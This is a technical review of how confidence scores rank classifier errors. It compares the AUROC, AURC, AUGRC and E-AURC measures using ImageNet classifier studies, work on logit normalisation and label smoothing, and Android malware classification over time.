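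| Right predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456% | 0.29% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605% | 0.30% |

AURC is the only measure of ranking or selective performance here that gets worse with every step. Ding and colleagues recommend it for this reason and warn that AUROC gives researchers an incentive to reduce accuracy when they design confidence scores. They make the same objection to E-AURC and to the area under a precision-recall curve for detecting errors, which rises from 0.43 to 0.92 over these steps.

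AUROC rises because the changed predictions were misordered. A right answer with very low confidence ranks below many wrong ones. AUROC is computed only from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so once the low-confidence answer is made wrong, its pairs with other wrong answers no longer count. It still ranks below nearly all the right answers, which is now the correct order. Calculated from the printed figures, the number of misordered pairs falls from about 282,000 to 136,000 after 300 changes. The unconditional ranking risk, L, also falls by half, so using it instead of AUROC wouldn't answer the objection.

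Galil and colleagues reply that the experiment is artificial. They argue that a network that changes its prediction would probably change its confidence too, and that keeping the softmax response fixed would require a precise change in its outputs. This is more likely than they suggest, because the experiment alters only the least confident predictions. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. A slight change during training can turn these into 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, which changes the prediction but leaves the confidence at 0.41.

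They also argue that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement. But if the process continues until AUROC reaches 1, the user gains nothing, even though the altered network then resembles Model B, whose confidence separates all its right answers from its wrong ones. In the ten predictions, a perfect AUROC would require turning every right answer ranked below the first error into a wrong one, leaving only the top three right. The original model gives the same three right answers with its threshold at 0.94. If the user lowers the threshold to accept seven predictions, the original model makes one error and the altered model makes four.

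Their third reply is that across the 523 real networks, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the network with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. This shows that a high AUROC doesn't usually come from low accuracy. Low accuracy could still raise AUROC in particular comparisons. Among the study's 15 EfficientNetV2 networks, the correlation was −0.70.

Galil and colleagues give a better argument against using AURC as the replacement. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. But ViT-B/32-SAM is more than 95% accurate at any coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't exceed 95% at any coverage. A user who needs more than 95% accuracy would choose the wrong network by comparing AURC.

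Ding and colleagues are right that AUROC alone shouldn't decide between two classifiers, but their experiment doesn't show that AUROC measures ranking badly. The altered network's confidence separates its own errors better because many of the new errors are on inputs where confidence was already low. The objection doesn't apply when two scores rank the predictions of one classifier, because the error rate is fixed. When a new training method raises AUROC, its accuracy and its selective risk at the coverage the user needs can show whether the method has merely added easily detected errors.

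## 2023 to 2025: What 523 ImageNet classifiers showed, and the causes found since

Galil and colleagues compared 523 pretrained image classifiers from two public libraries, Torchvision and Timm. Other researchers had trained these networks, mostly to be as accurate as possible on ImageNet. Galil and colleagues used the softmax response as the confidence function, so the results describe how well a network ranks its errors when nobody has tuned its scores.

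Public networks differ in many ways at once, such as size, training data and optimiser. To measure the effect of a single training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and were trained identically except for that method. For temperature scaling, they fitted each network's temperature on 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000.

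### The best and worst rankings

AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. ViT-L/16-384 had the highest AUROC. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the type of network used in language models. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest, although the two networks are almost equally accurate when they answer on every image (87.1% and 85.6%, respectively, in Cattelan and Silva's measurements).

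The classifiers differ much more when they can abstain. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Its selective risk rises again at low coverage because errors are more common among its most confident predictions than among slightly less confident ones.

Only vision transformers reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the images, and at any given size the best of them ranked their errors better than other networks. More training data doesn't explain this. Plex L is a large vision transformer pretrained on 4 billion images, partly to get good uncertainty estimates. Its AUROC was 0.877, while the smaller ViT-L/16-384, trained on far fewer images, had an AUROC of 0.885.

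### Distillation, pretraining and dropout

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network. It raised AUROC in almost every pair, with the largest median gain of any training method in the study, and it also improved ECE the most. The teacher didn't need to be good at ranking its own errors. In one group of pairs, the student was a pruned copy of its teacher (a copy with parts of the network removed), and it still did better than the teacher, though apparently on only one of the two measures. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement.

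Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled photographs, slightly improved ECE but lowered AUROC. In a separate comparison of eight pairs of vision transformers, the same pretraining raised AUROC by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC in all 11 networks tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the same scale, which agrees with the 2017 results on ImageNet. But the comparison also changed the confidence score. The dropout version used the entropy of the softmax outputs averaged over 30 runs, while the baseline used the softmax response of a single run. For VGG-16, AUROC dropped by 1.7 points. Cattelan and Silva's figures for the same network show that replacing softmax response with entropy lowers AUROC by about 1.0 point even without dropout, so the choice of score may explain more than half of the drop.

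### Accuracy and ranking within a family

Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across all 523 networks (0.03), but within families of similar architectures the correlation was often strong, positive in some families and negative in others. The table also shows the correlation between accuracy and calibration, where a positive value means that more accurate networks have a lower ECE.

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
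|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| ViT, best training recipes | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT with distillation | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 | 0.39 |

XCiT is another type of vision transformer, while DLA and ResNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. In the XCiT family, more accurate networks were better calibrated but ranked their errors worse. The opposite was true in the DLA family. Distillation reversed the sign of the correlation between accuracy and calibration for XCiT.

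Many of the other families had only four to eight members, and correlations in such small groups can easily be due to chance. If accuracy and AUROC were unrelated, a family of five networks would still show a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, 23% of the time.

### How a temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of the networks, although its purpose is calibration. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme, while AUROC tended to fall for networks with a temperature above 1.

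The first section gave an example in which a change of temperature reversed the order of two inputs. To find the temperature at which such a reversal happens, write z₁ for the largest logit and divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁/T):

softmax response = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)/T))

The sum covers all classes except the predicted one. Each class contributes more the closer its logit is to the largest. Here are two inputs with four classes:

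| Logits | Softmax response at T = 1 | Softmax response at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.948 |
| 1, 0, −10, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

The first input has three rival classes, each two units behind, so its sum is 3·exp(−2/T). The second has in effect one rival, one unit behind, so its sum is about exp(−1/T). At a temperature of 1, the sums are 0.41 and 0.37, so the second input ranks higher. At 0.5, they are 0.05 and 0.14, so the first ranks higher. The order changes at a temperature of 0.91, where exp(1/T) = 3.

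With two classes, the sum has only one term and the softmax response is

1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

At any temperature, this increases with the gap z₁ − z₂, so the input with the larger gap always ranks higher.

With more than two classes, the temperature determines how much the logits below the second-largest affect the confidence ranking. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking approaches a ranking by the gap between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, it approaches a ranking by the gap between the largest logit and the average of all the logits.

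ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many tiny probabilities can add up to a large total. Suppose a network gives one image a logit of 7 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others. Its softmax response is only 0.52, although no other class has a probability above 0.05%. For a second image, the predicted class has a logit of 9, another class has 8 and the rest have 0. The softmax response is higher, at 0.67, even though the second class has a probability of 0.25. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 changes the scores to 0.999 and 0.88, so the first image now ranks higher. This order is better only if predictions like the first are right more often, so the temperature has to be chosen using labelled data.

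### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva examined whether networks such as EfficientNet-V2-XL lack the information to rank their errors or whether that information is poorly captured by the softmax response. They tested more than 20 confidence scores computed from the logits alone on 84 ImageNet classifiers, including all those in Torchvision and some that Galil and colleagues had singled out. Changing the score left each classifier's predictions the same, so any change in AURC came from the ranking.

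The best score was the largest logit after normalisation. It subtracts the average logit μ from every logit, then divides the largest by a measure of their overall size:

κ(x) = (z₁ − μ) / (Σₖ |zₖ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The user tries whole numbers up to 10 for p and keeps the one with the lowest AURC on held-out images. Networks that benefited usually did best with p between 5 and 8. When p is high, logits near the average add almost nothing to the sum. With p = 5, the two ImageNet examples above get scores of 1.00 and 0.92, so the image with no strong competing class again ranks first.

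The table shows normalised AURC for six of the networks, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. One temperature column uses the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the usual choice for calibration, and the other uses the temperature that minimises AURC.

| Network | Accuracy | Softmax response | Temperature for likelihood | Temperature for AURC | Normalised logits |
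|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 79.7% | 0.328 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.174 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.202 |
| ViT-B/16-SAM | 80.2% | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.158 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.151 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation removed 62% of the excess area and raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. The network can now reach 98% accuracy at 55% coverage, whereas with softmax response it could not reach 95% at any coverage. The network therefore already contained the information needed to rank most of its errors.

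Normalisation noticeably improved the ranking for 58 of the 84 networks. For the others, softmax response was already about as good as any alternative, and for some, such as VGG-16, normalisation made the ranking worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend comparing the two methods on held-out images and keeping softmax response where it does better. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p on ImageNet.

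The two temperature columns show again how calibration and ranking can conflict. Across the 84 networks, fitting the temperature to the likelihood reduced average ECE from 0.131 to 0.030 and normalised AURC by an average of 0.037. Fitting it to AURC left ECE at 0.104 but reduced normalised AURC by 0.058. (These averages count networks with negligible or negative gains as zero.)

The improvement also held on different images. ResNet-50 is 80.8% accurate on the original test images but only 69.8% accurate on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. To regain its original accuracy on ImageNetV2, it must abstain on 24% of the images with softmax response and 21% with normalised logits. On images with artificial corruption at the second of five levels, its accuracy is 58.9%, and it must abstain on 48% with softmax response and 41% with normalised logits. Cattelan and Silva had chosen p on uncorrupted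 images from the original set.

Their results pointed to underconfidence as the cause of the poor rankings, not the overconfidence they had expected. Networks that often gave probabilities above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already. The networks that improved most had given too much probability to unlikely classes. In EfficientNet-B3, for example, the classes ranked 100th or lower together had about twice the probability of the second-ranked class. Lowering the temperature or normalising the logits made the combined probability of those classes negligible.

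### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

Underconfidence can come from training with soft labels, which spread the target probability over several classes. Cattelan and Silva suspected two such techniques, mixup and label smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues tested label smoothing in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024).

An ordinary training label gives the true class a target of 1 and the others 0. Label smoothing with strength α multiplies these K targets by 1 − α and then adds α/K to each, so the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each other class. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, these are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, and some ImageNet models were trained with it even though their papers don't mention it.

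Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, changing only the smoothing strength α between runs. They left out mixup and similar methods because these also alter the labels. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at high coverage but raised it at lower coverage, and stronger smoothing raised it more. With selective risk limited to 1%, every network trained with smoothing had coverage close to zero.

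The effect was similar on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. In one scene, two networks misclassified part of a pavement as road. The one trained with label smoothing did so with much higher confidence than the one trained with ordinary labels.

This is surprising because smoothing shouldn't change the ranking if the network learns its targets perfectly. A class with true probability p gets the target (1 − α)p + α/K, which still increases with p. The damage must therefore arise where the network fits the data imperfectly.

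Xia and colleagues explain it through the gradients that training uses to adjust the logits. For each class, the loss changes with the logit at a rate equal to the output probability minus the target, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Smoothing lowers the target for the predicted class by α(1 − 1/K) if the prediction is right and raises it by α/K if it is wrong. If q(x) is the probability that the prediction is wrong, smoothing therefore adds an average downward push on the largest logit of

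(1 − q(x)) · α(1 − 1/K) − q(x) · α/K = α(1 − q(x) − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down most when the prediction is most likely to be right, which makes right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart.

The calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the network gives both inputs the same outputs, ordinary training pushes the reliable prediction's logit up by 0.55 more than the doubtful one's. Smoothing reduces this difference to 0.495, only a tenth less. The formula alone would not predict the loss of nearly all coverage at 1% risk, which was found in experiments.

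Normalising the logits largely repaired the damage in these experiments. Xia and colleagues argue that smoothing leaves wrong predictions with relatively large logits, and that normalisation helps by lowering the confidence of predictions whose largest logit is high.

### Soft labels and the vision transformers

Xia and colleagues point out that many of the networks that ranked poorly in 2023 had been trained with label smoothing. But label smoothing cannot fully explain why some vision transformers did so much better than others. Galil and colleagues list the settings of seven training recipes for these transformers. The three that produced the excellent rankings all used label smoothing with α = 0.1, while one of the four less successful recipes used none.

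CutMix, which produces a different kind of soft label, fits the pattern better. It pastes part of one training image into another and divides the target between their classes in proportion to area. All four of the less successful recipes used it, and none of the three successful ones did. Galil and colleagues considered whether such techniques could explain the good rankings and dismissed the idea because the best recipes didn't use them. But the table is also consistent with CutMix having harmed the other four.

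Seven recipes are too few to settle the matter, especially as they differ in many other settings. Batch size, the number of images used in each training step, separates the two groups just as well. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others. Galil and colleagues named it as the only remaining possible cause but doubted that a factor of two could have such a large effect.

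Soft labels aren't always harmful. Distillation also uses them, but the teacher's probabilities vary by image and can show which images are hard or which classes look alike. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small probability on every image.

### How much a better score can gain

Even after normalisation, EfficientNet-V2-XL is well short of a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot studied this shortfall by comparing a model's accuracy at each coverage with that of an ideal ordering, which accepts all right predictions before any wrong one. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) summarises their work, they proved a bound on the gap that separates five sources:

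- Bayes noise, where the input does not determine the label
- approximation error, where the model cannot represent the true class probabilities accurately
- ranking error, where the score puts inputs in the wrong order
- statistical noise from using a finite sample
- slack from the implementation or from changes in the data

They checked the role of each source in controlled experiments on artificial data and standard image sets.

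Chow's example with two overlapping intervals shows the effect of Bayes noise alone. The best classifier is right on 7/8 of the inputs, so the ideal ordering makes no errors up to 7/8 coverage. The best possible score has a selective risk of 9.5% there, because reaching that coverage requires accepting two thirds of the overlap, where a third of the predictions are wrong.

Calibrating all the scores with one increasing function cannot narrow the gap, but temperature scaling and normalisation can, because they can change how the inputs are ranked.

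For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation reduced AURC from 0.070 to 0.034, while the lowest possible value at its accuracy is 0.011. The predictions and test images were the same, so the reduction must have come from better ranking, which means ranking error accounted for at least 62% of the original excess over that minimum. The remaining 38% could be further ranking error or noise that no score can remove, and the risk-coverage curve alone cannot show which.

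### The 2023 comparisons with better scores

Tuning the scores can change which network a user should choose. Galil and colleagues had preferred ViT-B/32-SAM to EfficientNet-V2-XL for users who need more than 95% accuracy, although EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall and had the better AURC. With normalised logits, EfficientNet-V2-XL becomes the better choice because it reaches 98% accuracy at 55% coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM reaches it at only 36%.

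The near-zero correlation between accuracy and ranking also depended on the softmax response. After tuning, the more accurate of the 84 networks tended to rank their errors better too, and the networks' order by AURC almost matched their order by accuracy. That match is partly due to AURC itself depending on accuracy. One exception is ViT-B/32-SAM, which is only 73.7% accurate but has a normalised AURC of 0.169, the same as EfficientNet-V2-XL after tuning.

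The best vision transformers keep some of their lead. ViT-B/16-SAM and RegNetX-1.6GF have similar accuracy, but their normalised AURCs differ by 0.170 with softmax response. The difference falls to 0.017 when each network uses the better of its two scores. In 2023, Galil and colleagues found the same families ahead after temperature scaling, but they fitted the temperatures to the likelihood, which leaves much of the ranking error uncorrected.

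The finding from the 523 classifiers that temperature scaling usually improves the ranking still holds, and choosing the temperature to minimise AURC increases the gains. The benefit of distillation is less certain. Matched pairs of distilled and undistilled networks show that distillation improves the ranking by softmax response, but Cattelan and Silva's 84 networks include no such pairs. If distillation helps mainly by preventing underconfidence, normalising the logits of the undistilled networks could give much of the same improvement without retraining.

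## 2024 to 2026: Which summary measure to report

Galil and colleagues compared networks mainly by AUROC, while Cattelan and Silva tuned their confidence scores by AURC. The choice of measure can decide which of two scores looks better, even for a single classifier. Suppose a second confidence function ranks the ten predictions from the first section so that the three errors are at places 6, 7 and 9 instead of 4, 8 and 10:

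| | Errors at 4, 8, 10 | Errors at 6, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both orderings rank 16 of the 21 mixed pairs correctly, so their AUROC is equal. Their risk-coverage curves cross. The second ordering has lower selective risk at coverages of 0.4 and 0.5, and the first has lower risk at 0.7 and 0.9. The second ordering has the better AURC, but the two have equal AUGRC, a measure that Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024.

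### What one error adds

AURC averages the selective risk over ten thresholds. An error at place k is among the accepted predictions at every threshold from the k-th onwards. When the model answers j inputs, the error adds 1/j to the selective risk, so it adds

(1/10) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/10)

to AURC. The errors at places 4, 8 and 10 add 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010, for a total of 0.153. Those at places 6, 7 and 9 add 0.065, 0.048 and 0.021, for a total of 0.134. An error in first place would add 0.293, or 29 times as much as one in last place.

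In a large population, let G be the share of inputs with lower confidence than the error. The model accepts the error at every coverage c from 1 − G to 1, and at each of these the error counts 1/c. Its weight in AURC is therefore

∫ from 1 − G to 1 of dc/c = −ln(1 − G)

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* derives this weight and shows that AURC is the average loss after each loss is multiplied by it.

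AUGRC is the area under a different curve. Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with what they call generalised risk, which divides the errors among accepted inputs by the number of all inputs:

generalised risk = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) = coverage × selective risk

This is the error rate E that Chow plotted against the rejection rate. An accepted error now counts as 1 at every coverage instead of 1/c, so its weight in the area is G.

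| Share of inputs with lower confidence, G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The two weights are almost the same for doubtful predictions but differ greatly for confident ones. An error at G = 0.99 raises AURC as much as 90 errors at G = 0.05, and it raises AUGRC as much as 20 of them. Both weights increase with G, so ranking inputs by expected loss optimizes both measures, which differ only in how they compare imperfect rankings.

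### From pairs of predictions to AUGRC

Because the weight is G, AUGRC is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is an error and the second has lower confidence. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The second prediction is right. A draw of one error followed by one right prediction has probability acc · (1 − acc), where acc is the accuracy, and the error ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
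- The second prediction is also an error. Two errors have probability (1 − acc)², and the first ranks higher half of the time.

Adding the two gives the formula of Traub and colleagues for the 0/1 loss:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.238 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.095, while the value in the table is 0.11. They differ because the same input can be drawn twice. Of the 100 possible draws of two inputs, 11 count toward the table's value: 5 misordered pairs, 3 pairs of different errors in the order that counts, and 3 draws of the same error twice. The formula counts each of those last 3 as one half. The difference is (1 − acc)/(2n), which is negligible for a test set of thousands.

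Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that, given two random inputs, the model either gets both wrong or gets one wrong and ranks it above the one it gets right. In the example, that probability is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, which is twice the AUGRC, so their description needs a factor of one half.

When two scores rank the predictions of the same classifier, accuracy is fixed and the formula makes AUGRC depend only on AUROC, so the two measures always agree on which score is better. When the classifiers differ, AUGRC adds information because every additional error raises it. This addresses Ding and colleagues' objection to AUROC. On their altered network, AUROC improves, but AUGRC worsens from 0.39% to 0.43%.

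### Five requirements for a measure

Traub and colleagues chose AUGRC because it meets five requirements that they set for any measure covering all thresholds:

1. It depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It grades the ranking in a way that is as easy to interpret as AUROC.
4. It works with any confidence function, including one from a separate model.
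5. It works with losses other than the 0/1 loss, for example when one class is much rarer than the others.

AUROC ignores accuracy and applies only to predictions that are either right or wrong, so it fails the first, second and fifth requirements. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood fail the second because they also depend on calibration, and the fourth because they need class probabilities. AURC fails the second and third.

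To see how AURC fails, compare two classifiers on ten inputs each:

| | Errors at 1, 9, 10 | Errors at 4, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The second classifier has lower accuracy and a worse AUROC than the first, but a better AURC, because the first classifier's most confident prediction is wrong. Traub and colleagues construct a similar case with 20 predictions.

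Whether this counts against AURC depends on the coverage a user needs. Someone who needs answers on 30% of inputs should choose the second classifier, which makes no errors at that coverage. At 80% coverage, the first makes one error and the second makes four. The second and third requirements define a good ranking by its AUROC, so any measure that gives extra weight to confident errors will fail them. AURC does improve consistently in a weaker sense, since correcting an error or moving it down the ranking always lowers AURC.

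Traub and colleagues also argue, without relying on AUROC, that before a threshold is set, a developer should ask how likely it is that an input will get a wrong answer that the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers, which is what a patient wants to know once the threshold is in place. If a clinic sends 1,000 scans through a classifier with a selective risk of 5%, it gets 5 undetected errors at a coverage of 0.1 and 45 at a coverage of 0.9. AURC treats the two cases as equally bad, while AUGRC reflects the number of errors. But the clinic's doctors also get only 100 answers to read in the first case, and each is as unreliable as in the second.

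### How much the rankings of methods change

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice matters in practice by reusing the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, with 13 confidence functions on six image datasets. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set, ranked the functions on each resample by AURC and by AUGRC, and averaged the ranks. On five of the six datasets, the top three functions or their order differed between the two measures.

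Their statistical tests indicated that the order under each measure was stable. But the tests treat the 500 resamples as separate evidence although they all come from one test set, so with enough resampling almost any difference would become significant. The researchers also chose two settings separately for each measure, the payoff in Deep Gamblers and whether to use dropout, which could explain some of the changes in ranking. A changed ranking shows that the measures differ but doesn't show which one is right.

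A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows where the disagreement comes from. The Deep Gamblers network, with its reserve as the rejection score, had better accuracy and AUROC than a network scored by Monte Carlo dropout, but worse AURC. Only four of its 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of images, but those four were enough to produce tall peaks at the left of its risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both networks and found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. If a label is wrong, the network may have been right, and AURC then gives the most weight to mistakes in the test set.

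### Estimating the area from a sample

Confident errors are also rare, so a small test set may contain one or none by chance. With 1,000 test images, a single error at the top of the ranking adds 0.0075 to AURC but only 0.001 to AUGRC. The increase in AURC is larger than the AURC of 0.0044 that Ding and colleagues measured for their unaltered network.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* studies how well a sample estimates the AURC of the whole population. If r is an input's rank counted from the least confident, the usual formula gives its loss the weight

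Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵣ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

On average, this is slightly too high for inputs with low confidence and too low for those with high confidence. The largest possible weight in a sample is Hₙ, which is 2.9 for ten inputs and 9.8 for 10,000, whereas −ln(1 − G) has no upper limit. The weights of the most confident inputs are also the least certain. Among 1,000 inputs, the middle one has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of 0.03, and the most confident one has a weight of 7.5 with a typical error of 1.3.

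The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true AURC at a rate of √(ln n / n). Going from 100 to 10,000 examples therefore shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of 7. The abstract gives the rate as √(ln n)/n, which would mean a factor of about 70, but the proof supports only the slower rate. An average of n random losses cannot in general converge faster than 1/√n.

The paper also examines SELE, Franc and colleagues' approximation of AURC. SELE gives each loss the weight r/n, as the sample AUGRC does, so the two are equal. For the ten predictions, SELE is 0.11 and AURC is 0.153. In experiments on image sets and Amazon reviews, with samples of 8 to 1,024 examples, SELE was well below AURC. Larger samples did not close the gap, because SELE converges to AUGRC instead.

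Twice SELE can be less than AURC, contrary to what Franc and colleagues claimed. For example, if only the most confident of five predictions is wrong, AURC is 0.457 and twice SELE is 0.40.

As a training loss, SELE did almost as well as estimates of AURC itself. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with any of them lowered AURC from 0.050 to 0.045, compared with further training on the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-100, SELE reached 0.0658 and the AURC estimates 0.0653, down from 0.0665. (The CIFAR-10 areas are about ten times as large as other papers report for that dataset, so the differences between losses are more informative than the values.)

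### Malware that changes from month to month

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but chose to report E-AURC. They study classifiers that label Android apps as harmless or malicious and pass the doubtful ones to an analyst. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an app, no analyst sees it, however strict the threshold. They chose E-AURC because it emphasises these errors. They also report a measure of detection performance, because E-AURC also depends on accuracy.

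The study's main dataset has about 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024. Each classifier trains on the 2021 apps, then classifies the later ones month by month. After each month it receives correct labels for 400 apps, usually the ones it classified with the least confidence, and retrains. The study compares 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score over 30 months.

E-AURC and AUGRC ordered the combinations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The gap between two of the classifiers, DRMD and DeepDrebin, was 0.87 percentage points by E-AURC and 0.26 by AUGRC. Much of the difference comes from the measures' different scales. At the typical error rate of 8.1%, a random ranking has an E-AURC of 7.8 points and an AUGRC only 3.7 points above its minimum. The gaps are about 11% and 7% of these values.

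The remaining difference comes from DRMD's most confident predictions. It was wrong on 13.0% of the top 1%, which is higher than its overall error rate, and on 5.5% of the top 10%. Yet DRMD was the best at detecting malware, and the month's 400 least confident predictions included slightly more of its errors than of DeepDrebin's. A team of analysts that reviews a fixed number of apps would therefore have little reason to prefer DeepDrebin. A company that automatically installs only the apps with the most confident verdicts would have a reason to prefer it.

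AUROC can hide this problem almost completely. One score, from a method called CADE, measures how far an app is from the centres of known groups, on the assumption that errors lie far from them. Its AUROC was 0.56 in the first six months and 0.51 in the last six, slightly better than chance. But the classifier was wrong on 16.8% of the 1% of apps that CADE ranked as most reliable, and its selective risk stayed above 8.1% up to a coverage of about 35%. This combination had the worst E-AURC of the 16.

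Giving confident errors extra weight is useful only if they really are errors. In this dataset, an app counts as malware if at least two antivirus programs flag it, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can change over time. Some of the most heavily weighted errors may therefore come from wrong antivirus labels, as with the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images.

The study uses AUROC to track changes over time because all 16 combinations got worse at detecting malware during the 30 months, and a rising error rate would raise the other areas even if the ranking stayed the same. AUROC fell for 13 of the 16. For one classifier, the AUROC of a score that compares each app with its nearest labelled neighbours fell from 0.62 to 0.48, while the AUROC of softmax response on the same predictions went from 0.64 to 0.65. On another dataset, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's AUROC fell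 from 0.76 to 0.46 while its detection improved steadily, so measuring detection alone can miss a decline in ranking.

These AUROC values are averages over separate months. If the months were pooled, only 3.7% of the mixed pairs would come from the same month, and the AUROC would mostly reflect how scores drift between months. Pooling also reversed the order of the two methods with the lowest E-AURC.

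### When the loss is the wrong one

A good ranking of errors did not guarantee better results on the accepted apps. Herzog and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of malware that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious apps it detects, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious apps it misses. DeepDrebin had the lowest E-AURC, but abstaining on roughly 400 apps a month lowered its F1 from 38.5% to 31.1%. Abstaining lowered F1 for nine of the 16 combinations.

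Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, detects 40 malicious ones, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms. Its error rate is 8% and its F1 is 50%. It then withholds 30 doubtful apps, of which 20 are correct detections, 5 are missed malware and 5 are false alarms. A third of the withheld predictions are wrong, so the ranking is useful, and selective risk falls to 7.2%. But F1 falls to 36%, because the classifier has withheld half of its correct detections and F1 does not count the harmless apps it identifies correctly.

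With the 0/1 loss, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC cannot reflect this, because that loss treats a missed malicious app and a false alarm alike. Unlike AUROC, AURC and AUGRC can also use a loss that counts missed malware more heavily.

### Matching the measure to the user

| Measure | What it measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at a set coverage, or coverage at a required accuracy | Performance at one operating point | The user knows the requirement |
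| AURC | Average error rate among accepted answers, with all coverages equally likely | Comparing whole systems when confident errors are costly and the labels are reliable |
| AUGRC | Average share of all inputs that get a wrong answer | Comparing whole systems by the number of undetected errors |
| E-AURC | The part of AURC that a perfect ranking would remove | Comparing scores for one classifier, or alongside accuracy |
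| AUROC | How often a right prediction ranks above a wrong one | Comparing rankings when accuracy differs between models or months |
| ECE | Agreement between stated confidence and accuracy | The user reads the score as a probability |

Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for users who know only the useful range of coverage. It is similar to Galil and colleagues' partial average of selective risk.

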